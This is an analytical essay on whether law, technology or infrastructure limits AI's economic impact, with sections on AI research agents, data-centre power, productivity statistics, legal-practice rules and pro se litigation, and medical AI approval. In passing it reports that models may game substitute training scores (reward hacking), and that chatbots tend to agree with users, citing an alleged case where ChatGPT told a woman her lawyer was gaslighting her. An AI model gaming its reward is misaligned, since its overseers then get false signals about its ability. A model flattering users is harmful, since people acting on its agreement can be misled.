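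Automatic checks also make training easier because developers can let a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reward the correct answers. Nobody can cheaply score a million logos or research plans this way, so developers need a substitute score. Huxiu warns that a model may then learn to exploit flaws in the score while its real ability gets worse.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of AI on more open-ended work. AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement.

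The agents could measure whether their techniques worked but had difficulty deciding what to try, so a good test isn't always enough. The evaluation uses only one paper so far, which makes the 15% a weak guide to research in general, and the agents predate Fable 5.2. Still, this result and the Bun port suggest that AI's progress is uneven even within a single unlicensed field, since agents can rewrite half a million lines of code from an original but struggle to invent one good method on their own.

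OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also calls this frontier jagged. The research outputs it tracks include lines of code changed, the number of experiments and a score for the capabilities of OpenAI's models. Only the capability score is close to what an economist would call output, because a laboratory could change ten times as many lines of code without getting better models.

This pattern complicates comparisons between licensed and unlicensed work, because many licensed tasks, such as judging a patient's symptoms or a client's chances in court, also lack a quick automatic test. If AI spreads slowly in those tasks, licensing can't explain the whole delay, since unlicensed work that is equally hard to check would have lagged too. A fair comparison would match a doctor's diagnosis with something like a consultant's advice to a company, rather than with software.

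### Computing power and electricity

Computing power and electricity could limit the use of AI even where it does the work well and nobody forbids it. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of all electricity consumption. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, or growth of about 15% a year. These figures include data centres that do no AI work.

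Training a leading model takes months and power on the scale of gigawatts, and Huxiu points out that new capacity has to wait for chips and for buildings that take years to complete. A laboratory can rewrite a program in 11 days but can't build a power station in that time. (Export controls also keep chips out of some countries.)

The shortage of computing power doesn't seem to be stopping the strongest laboratories for now. METR's team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Anthropic also charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, at $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model produces. One would expect prices to rise if computing power were getting scarcer relative to demand. The cut is only weak evidence, though, because competition or more efficient software could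 lower prices even during a shortage.

Bellon and colleagues report that some British data centres wait up to five years for a grid connection, a delay that includes both physical work and official decisions. Engineers have to build substations and lay cables, which takes time under any law. Planners have to approve the route, and regulators decide how the queue works. If places go to whoever applied first, a project that will never be built can hold up one that is ready to start. Regulators can change the order without any new equipment.

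Suppose approval takes two of the data centre's five years and construction takes the other three. Abolishing the approval would save two years, and building twice as fast would save a year and a half. If the two steps instead overlap completely and construction takes longer, abolishing the approval saves nothing. The five-year total alone doesn't show which case applies, so it is wrong to attribute the whole wait to either regulation or engineering.

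A delayed data centre also doesn't delay local AI use by as much, because a firm in Manchester can use a model that runs on computers in Virginia. Anthropic charges 10% more than its standard price to customers who need their work processed inside the United States, which suggests that location isn't a large part of the cost there. Local processing could cost much more in countries that have few data centres or whose privacy laws require data to stay in the country. Britain's grid queue probably holds back investment in data centres much more than it holds back British firms' use of AI.

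### The national productivity figures

If AI were already raising output quickly wherever the law allows, some of the effect should appear in national statistics. US labour productivity (output per hour worked) in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the fastest rise since 2020. Output grew while hours worked didn't change, as one would expect if AI were doing more of the work.

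It would be a mistake to make much of one quarter. Productivity rose 2.4% over the whole year, so the other three quarters together must have grown at an annual rate of only about 1.6%. The longer comparisons are also less exciting:

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

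Growth has been 0.8 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than in the sluggish period before it. AI can't have caused all of this increase, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Growth in the latest year was barely faster than the average since late 2019 and only 0.2 points above the long-run rate.

The release contains no data on AI, so any estimate of AI's contribution has to rely on other sources. The 27% labour saving from the 2023 experiments allows a rough guess. If workers use AI for an hour and a half a week, the average in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, they save a little over half an hour, or about 1.4% of a 40-hour week. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is about a third of a percentage point a year. This estimate could be too low, because agents now work unsupervised for hours, or too high, because most executives in that survey had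 seen no effect.

An effect of that size would be hard to find in the data. The first estimate of growth over the year, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower than the revised one, a difference nearly as large as the guess about AI. Labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment, so a clear increase wouldn't prove that TFP had risen.

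### Have unlicensed sectors pulled ahead?

If law is the main limit on AI, productivity should be growing faster in sectors with few licences than in the rest. The quarterly figures don't divide the economy by licensing, but they offer some indirect evidence. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the year and has grown only 0.3% a year since late 2019. Few factory tasks are reserved for people, so this doesn't fit that view well. It is weak evidence about chatbots and coding agents, though, because most factory work is physical and AI in robots is much less advanced.

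Productivity at corporations outside finance rose 5.0% over the year, twice as fast as in business overall. The gap is large, but it is hard to interpret and so gives the law-first view only weak support. The group leaves out banks and insurers, which are heavily regulated, but it includes airlines, drug makers and companies that run hospitals, which are heavily regulated too. It also includes most of the factories whose productivity fell.

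Defenders of the law-first view also argue that a software firm that needs no license still sells to regulated customers. A company might write a new hospital records system in a month and then wait a year while the hospital's lawyers and safety officers review it. Its programmers would look very productive, but its sales, and therefore its measured output, would hardly change. On this view, licensing and safety rules slow the whole economy through its supply chains, and no comparison group is truly unregulated.

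The reply works reasonably well for national statistics, since health care, finance and government buy a lot of software and services. It can't explain how AI performs before its work is sold. No regulator took part when the judges rejected 141 of Fable 5.2's freelance projects, or when agents reached 15% of a human researcher's result. DeepMind's engineers also had to step in during changes to their own laboratory's code.

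Timing may explain more than either side's theory. The third quarter of 2026 ended more than a month before Fable 5.2 came out, and a year earlier the best agent could complete one freelance project in 40. Firms have had little time to reorganise around systems that finish a large share of their work. If law is the main limit on growth, software companies that sell mostly to shops and other software companies should soon grow much faster than those that sell to hospitals and banks. If both groups grow slowly, the main limit is the technology or the firms.

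## Courts and legal services: rules, filings and judges' time

Courts and law firms work under some of the strictest licensing rules in the economy and keep unusually good records. For each lawsuit, US federal courts record the filing date, the type of case, whether each side had a lawyer and how the case ended. Researchers can therefore see what happened when AI that could draft a lawsuit became available to the public while the rules stayed much the same.

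### What the law keeps for lawyers and judges

US states restrict the unauthorised practice of law (UPL), which means providing legal services without a lawyer's licence. Utah's rule, reproduced in the papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), covers advising other people, or drafting documents for them, by applying the law to their particular circumstances. Breaking it is a misdemeanour. Anyone may publish general legal information, and people may represent themselves. A chatbot that explains how evictions work is therefore probably legal in Utah, but one that reads a tenant's lease and drafts a reply to the landlord probably isn't.

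These restrictions haven't always existed. In 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917, after companies began competing with lawyers for transactional and clerical work.

Most states also bar non-lawyers from owning a law firm or sharing its fees. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites a 2017 survey which found that lawyers charged $260 an hour but collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day. That comes to $52 for each hour at work, before expenses. Lawyers spent much of the rest of the day finding clients, doing administration and chasing payment. A large company with outside investors could centralise those chores, so the ownership rule can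 keep prices up even where AI does no legal work.

People without a law licence may sign their own court papers but not anyone else's. As early as 1841, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it.

Judging is the legal task most firmly reserved for humans. Curl and colleagues think that Article III of the US Constitution, which establishes the federal courts, probably requires human judges. The EU's AI Act is less strict. It classes AI as high-risk if it helps a judge research the facts and the law or apply the law to the facts. Courts may use such systems, but developers must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, and the Act's preamble reserves the final decision for a person. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on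 AI enters into force today* (2026). The new start date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

### Reform in the states

| Place | Position on legal help from AI or non-lawyers |
| --- | --- |
| Texas | Software is exempt from UPL if it clearly warns that it is no substitute for a lawyer |
| Colorado | The regulator won't prosecute AI tools that meet certain conditions |
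| Utah | A court committee's draft would exempt AI tools that carry disclaimers |
| Arizona | Non-lawyers may own law firms and share fees |
| New York | A bill would ban legal advice from chatbots |
| England and Wales | Legal advice needs no licence, but certain reserved activities do |

Colorado's non-prosecution policy for AI legal tools dates from September 2025 and runs for three years. A tool qualifies if lawyers supervise it or check its quality, it tells users that it isn't a lawyer, and its privacy practices are clear. The policy excludes cases that could lead to prison or that concern safety or child custody. It is the first of its kind, according to an ABA Journal report relayed in Berman's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*. Other states could copy it fairly easily, and IAALS, a legal-reform institute in Denver, has a toolkit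 to help them, *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*. But the policy only commits one office not to prosecute, so it presumably wouldn't stop a private company from suing.

The Texas exemption is much older. (The Utah committee's draft calls it recent, but the legislature passed it in 1999, after a court had treated a kit of legal forms as UPL.)

Utah ran the most ambitious experiment. In August 2020 its Supreme Court opened a "sandbox", which let approved organisations ignore some of the rules on UPL and ownership while officials watched for harm. The court hoped for services that needed hardly any lawyers, but the only one approved withdrew before launching. Officials also approved three services that combined software with some involvement by lawyers. In its draft report of 26 August 2026, the committee concludes that the sandbox came too early, since no commercially significant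 language model was available to the public in 2020. It estimates that AI became minimally good enough for complex legal tasks in 2025, and by then consumers were getting it directly from the AI companies.

Utah's regulatory sandbox came close to removing a rule while holding AI fixed. The state offered to lift the rules for organisations that passed its vetting, but this produced hardly any new technology, which suggests that AI's abilities were the binding constraint at the time. However, the sandbox also had only two full-time staff, approvals could take a long time, and investors disliked its changing rules. After the court tightened the entry requirements, the number of authorised organisations fell from 39 in 2022 to 11 in 2025. In Arizona, which kept its reform, the number rose from 19 to 136.

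The committee now recommends exempting any AI tool that warns its users that it isn't a lawyer, that what they tell it isn't privileged, and that it can make mistakes. This recommendation was still a draft when the members discussed it in September. According to the same draft, legal technology is thriving without any change in the rules. SixFifty, a company that applied to the sandbox early on, operates outside it and relies on disclaimers. Prosecutions for the unauthorized practice of law are rare across the country. Read literally, some states' definitions of the offense would even cover the software that millions of people use to file their taxes.

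### Two court cases

Rules against the unauthorised practice of law (UPL) can deter cautious organisations even when officials rarely enforce them. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in New York's form for answering a debt-collection suit. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond. The form has boxes to tick, but one asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", the defence that the other side waited too long. Upsolve feared that helping with the form might count as UPL, so it asked a federal court for protection under the First Amendment. The court granted it, but the appeals court removed the protection because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test.

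The suit against OpenAI tests whether the same rules apply to a general chatbot. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract and practising law without a licence, among other things. The contract was a woman's settlement of a disability claim. When her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen it, she allegedly asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer was gaslighting her. ChatGPT agreed, and she dismissed the lawyer. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that, according to the complaint, she then used ChatGPT to help prepare 21 motions, a subpoena, eight other papers and later a new lawsuit against Nippon. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, as *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports.

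OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case on the ground that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer and doesn't practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a way to widen access to justice while describing it as a text predictor that can't know or intend anything. Those claims are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, since a law textbook also helps people without intending anything. Nippon's better argument is that the defendant is OpenAI, which built the product, profits from it and can form intentions.

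The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. Even if Nippon wins, the case may not settle the general question, because Nippon sued under an Illinois law from the 1800s that was written for unlicensed individuals. Nippon did not sue under the 1917 ban on corporations, which looks like the more obvious fit.

### More people in court without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoner cases and organised mass litigation. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases were pro se, meaning that at least one party had no lawyer. The share rose to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. All but six states had more pro se cases in 2025 than in any year before ChatGPT.

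Nearly all the growth in pro se litigation came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in types of cases where people often went without a lawyer even before AI, such as civil rights and foreclosure. The pro se share barely changed in patent and product-liability cases, where a plaintiff needs experts and months of argument over evidence. This is roughly what one would expect if AI had made the first filing easy to write but left the rest of the lawsuit about as hard as before.

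Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* analysed about 2.8 million federal filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025 it was 22.3%. The 16.94% figure is close to Shah and Levy's 16.8% partly by coincidence, because theirs is for one year and Cohen-Sasson's covers the whole period since November 2022. Both studies also rely mainly on the same federal database, so neither independently confirms the other.

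More cases would matter less if judges could throw most of the new ones out quickly. Shah and Levy found no change in how long pro se cases last. The results of those that ended within 180 days changed only a little:

| Outcome of pro se cases | Before AI | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

The number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, an increase the percentages don't show. Hundreds more people each quarter are therefore getting something from their lawsuits, though sometimes very little.

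Cohen-Sasson looked for AI's influence in the text of the complaints, flagging those with sentences of unusually even length, a varied vocabulary and many words common in AI writing. The flagged complaints looked more professional, with 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 in the others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Their win rate was 6.4%, against 8.4% for the others, but that is about three wins out of 47 judgments, far too few to show a difference.

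More polished complaints fail more often, possibly because federal judges ask whether the facts make a claim plausible, and extra citations don't supply facts. Cohen-Sasson also suggests that AI removes two filters on weak claims. The work of drafting used to deter some people from filing them, and lawyers used to talk others out of it, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with its user. If so, AI may be bringing in weaker cases without making any individual case worse.

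AI clearly helps some people who sue without a lawyer. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, an engineering manager at Google, who asked about 80 lawyers and organisations to help him sue universities that had rejected his son. None took the cases, so he filed them himself with AI's help and has partly defeated a motion to dismiss. The same article quotes a defence lawyer about a woman who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, apparently using AI. The court dismissed her whole case, and the lawyer thinks she would have recovered something with proper representation.

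### Did AI cause the surge?

Neither study proves that it did, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, so there is no comparison group. Jason Tashea, of the National Center for State Courts, told Law360 Pulse that the important question is whether AI is driving lawsuits that otherwise wouldn't have come to court, and that nobody has been able to answer it.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. American households have more debt and are missing more payments, and people in financial trouble end up in court without lawyers. In 2025 the federal government also retreated from enforcing consumer and civil-rights law, which left people to bring their own suits. Pro se filings also rose after the financial crisis, long before AI could draft them. Georgetown Law puts that rise at 42% between 2008 and 2012, while Tashea puts it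 at nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Both rises were slower than the recent one, which was 52% in the two years to 2025.

A more serious problem for the argument from debt is that the number of defendants without lawyers fell in Shah and Levy's data, from 4,650 a year to 3,896. People who fall behind on their payments get sued, so debt should have increased that number. Hardship could still produce plaintiffs, such as workers who sue over losing their jobs, but that isn't the main route Georgetown Law describes.

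The retreat from enforcement fits the timing of the latest jump better. There were 18,280 more pro se cases in 2025 than the old average. About 55% of that increase came in 2025 itself, but the other 45% was already present in fiscal 2024, before the change of government. The retreat may therefore explain much of the increase, but it doesn't explain how the increase began.

Georgetown Law also distrusts software that claims to recognise AI writing. Shah and Levy ran such a detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged 18% in early 2026 and only one of the 800 from before 2023. That single false alarm is a good answer to the charge that nobody had tested the detector on legal text. It doesn't rule out missed cases, since light rewriting can hide AI's style, but those would make 18% too low. (The sample mixes complaints by lawyers with complaints by people without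 them, although Georgetown Law describes them all as pro se.)

Cohen-Sasson's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the surge visibly involves AI. About 35% of pro se filings since ChatGPT's release are in excess of the old average. In the two case categories the study examined closely, the share of complaints with AI's style rose by about 10 percentage points. If none of those complaints would have existed without AI, they would account for a bit more than a quarter of the extra filings. AI's true contribution could be smaller, because some of these people would have sued anyway, or a lot larger, because someone who asks a chatbot how to sue and then writes the complaint alone leaves no trace of AI in the text.

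A randomised experiment could show whether AI leads more people to sue without a lawyer, and how good their claims are. A court's self-help centre could offer an AI drafting tool to a random half of the people who ask for help, count how many in each half sue, and have lawyers rate the claims without knowing which half they came from. Almost anyone can already use a chatbot, so the tool would need to be clearly better than what people have now. Courts could more cheaply ask everyone who files alone whether they used AI and whether they would have sued without it. If New York bans legal advice from chatbots and its pro se filings fall compared with neighbouring states, that would be strong evidence that AI had been increasing them. Italy's ChatGPT ban provided a similar natural experiment for studying programmers.

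### Rules that stop organisations but not individuals

Curl and colleagues argue that better AI won't by itself make it cheaper for people to get the legal results they want. They see three bottlenecks: regulation, the contest between opposing sides, and the limited speed of human decision-makers. The federal filings are a fair test of all three, although Curl and colleagues wrote before either study of those filings appeared.

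The filings are evidence against the strong version of the argument about regulation. Rules against the unauthorized practice of law did not stop people from drafting complaints with AI. The rules exempt people who represent themselves, and the companies that run the big chatbots have so far accepted the risk of being sued. The rules therefore barely limit this use, at least until a court decides against OpenAI.

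The rules probably do hold back tools made for a particular legal problem. Sateesh Nori, who spoke to the Utah committee in May, helped develop one that deals with bad housing conditions and another that recovers tenants' deposits. Both might have to shut down if New York's bill passes. LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents, has faced UPL suits since 2011 and has had to change its business in at least two states. It is a little perverse that a legal-aid group with a carefully tested tool has to worry about prosecution when someone facing eviction can ask a general chatbot anything.

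Rules against the unauthorized practice of law still bar AI from representing anyone. In Rinehart's terms, these are rules about who may act. Zhong had to file his lawsuits and answer for them himself, in a language that isn't his first.

### When both sides have AI

Clients pay for briefs to help them win, but a brief's success depends partly on the other side's brief. If both lawyers become twice as productive, each may write twice as much without changing either client's chance of winning.

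Curl and colleagues give the example of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit where each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents much easier to search, which should have made discovery cheaper, but there were also far more documents, and lawyers could demand huge numbers of them or overwhelm the other side with them. Among the 200 largest US companies, average spending on big lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. An association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced over a thousand pages for every page used at trial. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence is thin and can't show that digitisation caused the rise in spending.

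Shah and Levy's docket data fit this argument quite well. A docket is the court's running list of everything that happens in a case, and they matched 46 million docket entries to the cases in their study. By mid-2025, a pro se case generated 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up 38% from before AI, while a case with lawyers on both sides generated 22.5, up 23%. The number of pro se cases had also grown, so each court was getting 158% more entries from them than it used to.

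Cases with lawyers add more docket entries in total than cases without them, because there are far more of them, even though the rise per case is smaller. If the number of cases with lawyers had stayed level, Shah and Levy's averages would imply about 36% more docket entries overall, with nearly 60% of the increase coming from those cases. This is a rough calculation, since the docket data cover 54 of the 94 federal districts. Shah and Levy also can't tell how much of the lawyers' extra activity is due to AI.

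Loosening UPL rules would not reduce this contest, and better AI might make it worse. But the contest doesn't affect all legal work. A simple will has no opposing side, so cheaper drafting should make it cheaper. Contracts fall somewhere in between. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016, perhaps because lawyers were trying to outwit each other or because the extra clauses dealt with real risks.

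### Judges' time

Everything the two sides file goes to a judge or the judge's staff. Congress sets the number of federal judges and has added few since 1990. According to Shah and Levy, official guidance also forbids judges to draft opinions with AI, though the practical effect is hard to know.

Federal courts still close cases as quickly as they did before the pandemic, despite the extra filings. The courts may have had time to spare, or judges may be giving each paper less attention, which wouldn't show up in the length of a case. Many of the new entries may also be routine notices that take a clerk a minute. AI has moved work from the people who write complaints to the people who read them, much as in a clinic where one doctor has to sign every report, but judges' time is not yet clearly the binding constraint in federal courts.

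State courts, which hear over 90% of US civil cases, may be under more strain. Curl and colleagues report that after debt collectors learned to file lawsuits cheaply, debt suits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. Some courts passed the cases to assistants, and others ran courtrooms without a judge. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold, and calculates that moving the country's entire civil legal-aid budget to the federal courts would add at most 30% to their capacity.

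An early report suggests that AI is helping Brazil's courts to resolve cases faster. Shah and Levy raise the possibility of a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI. Even Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who is keen on AI, is "not quite ready to be ruled by robots". Before a model could serve as a federal judge in the United States, the Constitution would have to change and the model's rulings would have to be trustworthy.

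Arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private person decide their dispute, could change sooner. Two scholars argue that the Federal Arbitration Act allows AI arbitrators, while another argues that it doesn't, because it refers to arbitrators with human pronouns. Curl and colleagues like the idea of offering AI arbitration alongside the courts, partly because it would produce data on how AI and human decisions compare. Consent is a problem, though, because companies often write arbitration into contracts that customers can't negotiate. Someone with a small debt might well choose a decision today over one in two years, but a bank shouldn't be able to make that choice for them.

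### Invented citations

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court decisions about such fabrications. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the database now has more than 2,000 decisions from around the world, most of them involving people without lawyers. A separate British tracker of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 on 28 October 2026, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

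Two thousand is small compared with the 41,490 pro se cases in US federal courts in 2025 alone. But it includes only the fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about, so the real total must be higher. A rising count doesn't mean that AI is getting less reliable, because far more people now use it. A 2026 decision may also concern a brief written with a 2025 model.

Invented cases are a technical failure that helps to keep the legal rules in place. The Utah committee cites them as a risk to consumers, and New York's bar association has used the shortcomings of AI models to argue that chatbots are close to breaking the law. But they are a weak reason for permanent rules, because they are among the easiest mistakes for software to catch. It only has to check whether the case is in the records, and the Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools that do this. It is harder to spot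 a real case that doesn't support the argument, or an argument that subtly damages the client's position. Those errors could keep a lawyer's review worthwhile long after AI models stop inventing cases.

### Should the lawyers' monopoly be looser?

In *Rebooting Justice* (2017), the law professor Benjamin Barton and Stephanos Bibas, now a federal appeals judge, argue for simpler courts, more technology and less reliance on lawyers. (Bibas later ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had copied legal case summaries to train its AI.) They argue this mainly because most people with an everyday legal problem can't afford a lawyer and there will never be enough free ones, so the realistic alternative to imperfect help is usually no help. The debt cases strongly support this argument. Since 70% of defendants lose because they don't respond, even a mediocre tool that gets them to tick the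 right boxes would be an improvement.

The case for protection is that clients can't easily judge legal work, even afterwards. A person who loses doesn't know whether a better lawyer would have won. Bad advice can also do permanent damage, as it may have done to the woman whose case the court threw out. Someone harmed could in theory sue the company behind the tool, but people who couldn't afford a lawyer the first time are unlikely to manage that.

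Evidence of harm from looser rules is scarce. Utah's sandbox office received only 20 complaints. The committee warns against reading much into this, because the data were poor and nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary lawyers. It also mentions research suggesting that most reports of unauthorized practice of law come from lawyers rather than consumers, and lawyers have an interest in keeping competitors out.

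On balance, loosening the rules on advice and forms seems better, especially for cases that people now lose by default. England and Wales already manage without a general ban, letting anyone give legal advice and licensing only certain activities, such as appearing in the higher courts. The benefit of loosening the rules is less clear for contested lawsuits. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismiss more of the AI-styled complaints, which suggests that drafting help alone does little for the average plaintiff in these lawsuits.

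### How much growth is at stake

*Opportunities and Challenges in Legal AI* (Garg and Ma, 2025) puts the global legal market at $1 trillion, roughly 0.9% of annual world output of around $110 trillion. That share is probably a little high, because market size counts all sales, including what law firms spend on rent and software. If AI doubled everything the sector produces at no extra cost, the world economy would see a one-time gain of about 0.9%. Spread over ten years, that is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, and only part of it depends on changing the rules.

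Some of that gain would also be illusory. If both sides of a lawsuit filed twice as many motions, that would count as more legal services, but nobody would be better off.

The larger effects are on the rest of the economy, which AI's legal work could help or hurt. Cheaper contracts and quicker settlements would help every business that uses them. But Dourado blames lawsuits, among other obstacles, for slow energy projects, and AI makes lawsuits cheaper too. If opponents of a power line can file five times as many objections and the courts have the same number of judges, the line will take longer to build.

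## Medicine: radiology, AI prescribing and human sign-off

Health care is a far larger part of the economy than legal services. Americans spent about $5.3 trillion on it in 2024, or 18% of GDP, according to the federal agency that runs Medicare. If AI made all of that care 10% cheaper, the gain under Hulten's theorem would be about 1.8% of GDP, or just under 0.2 percentage points a year over ten years. The evidence is also better in medicine than in law, because researchers have run randomised trials of medical AI and one state has suspended some of its rules to test the effects.

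### Devices, licences, payment and blame

A medical AI tool in the United States must satisfy several authorities that answer to different people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats most software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes two routes for software that reads scans. If a licensed physician will still read the scan and sign the report, the maker only has to show that the software performs as well as a product already on the market. If no physician will read the scan, the maker must also prove that the software rejects any scan that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or is otherwise beyond what it can handle. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, is one of the few products to have met this requirement. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with the disease, and it refers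 patients to a specialist if the photographs are poor.

Under a 2016 statute, software that makes recommendations to health professionals isn't regulated as a medical device if they can check the reasons for themselves. The FDA used to expect exempt software to offer several options, but its January 2026 guidance tolerates a single recommendation where only one makes clinical sense. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly, so the new guidance helps a hospital's text-based assistant but not a radiology model or a prescribing chatbot.

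The FDA regulates products, while the states decide who may practise medicine and license only people. Insurers decide what to pay for. Medicare pays physicians a fee for interpreting scans, so a hospital that let software interpret them would generally have no physician's work to bill for.

Payment rules can also speed up the adoption of a technology that isn't worth using. In 2001 Medicare began paying radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) that they read with computer-aided detection, an early form of AI. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. The extra payment spread the software quickly and, as far as anyone can tell, lowered productivity. Medicare ended the payment in 2018.

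Liability is the remaining obstacle. Malpractice insurers often cover only diagnoses that a physician has reviewed, and one sells policies with a clause labelled "Absolute AI Exclusion". These limits are set by private contracts rather than laws, and they reflect doubt about how courts will treat AI's mistakes. A confident vendor can overcome them by taking on liability itself. The maker of IDx-DR, for example, promises to compensate clinics for the software's errors if they have used it according to its label.

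A hospital needs all of these approvals at once, so relaxing one of them may change nothing. In 2022, for example, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification under European device law for software that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. More than four years later, European hospitals still pay radiologists to read nearly everything.

### Radiologists after nine years of good test scores

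In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The FDA has since cleared more than 700 radiology models. High test scores have not been enough to displace radiologists. US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

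Much of Mousa's explanation is technical. A model's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data its developers didn't use. Many developers would not notice the drop, because 38% of the 2024 models with a known number of test sites were tested at only one. Hospitals use different scanners and record data differently, and training sets tend to leave out the dark, crooked and ambiguous images that radiologists see every day. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mislabels surgical staples as bleeding. Most models also perform only one task on one kind of scan, such as detecting broken ribs on a chest CT, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to get through a normal day.

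Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study found that staff radiologists in three hospitals spent 36% of their time on it. If AI had made reading instant, each could have handled about 1.6 times as many patients (1 divided by 0.64), with or without a change in the law. The figure is old, and a radiologist who reads scans from home for several hospitals probably spends much more of the day on images.

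Faster reading also doesn't have to mean fewer radiologists. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, and nobody lost their job. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, partly because doctors order more scans when the results come back sooner. This is good for growth if the extra scans benefit patients.

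Assistive tools offer the best way to separate the legal explanation from the technical one, because hospitals may already use them without replacing anyone. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists used AI. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had started using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. The sign-off rule can't explain those numbers, since these tools comply with it. I therefore expect that repealing the rule would have changed little until 2025. That may soon change, because the newest models can describe a whole scan instead of answering one question.

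A physician's signature is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. In a 2004 experiment, breast-screening specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest where the computer had missed the cancer, perhaps because the doctors took the absence of a prompt to mean that the film was clean. If doctors still defer to software like this, requiring them to sign takes a lot of their time and catches fewer errors than legislators assume.

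### The Swedish screening trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, gives the clearest measurement of what AI can add. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women who came for breast screening in 2021 and 2022 to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is normal in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The table combines results from Hernström and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) with the final results from Gommers and colleagues (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

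| | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
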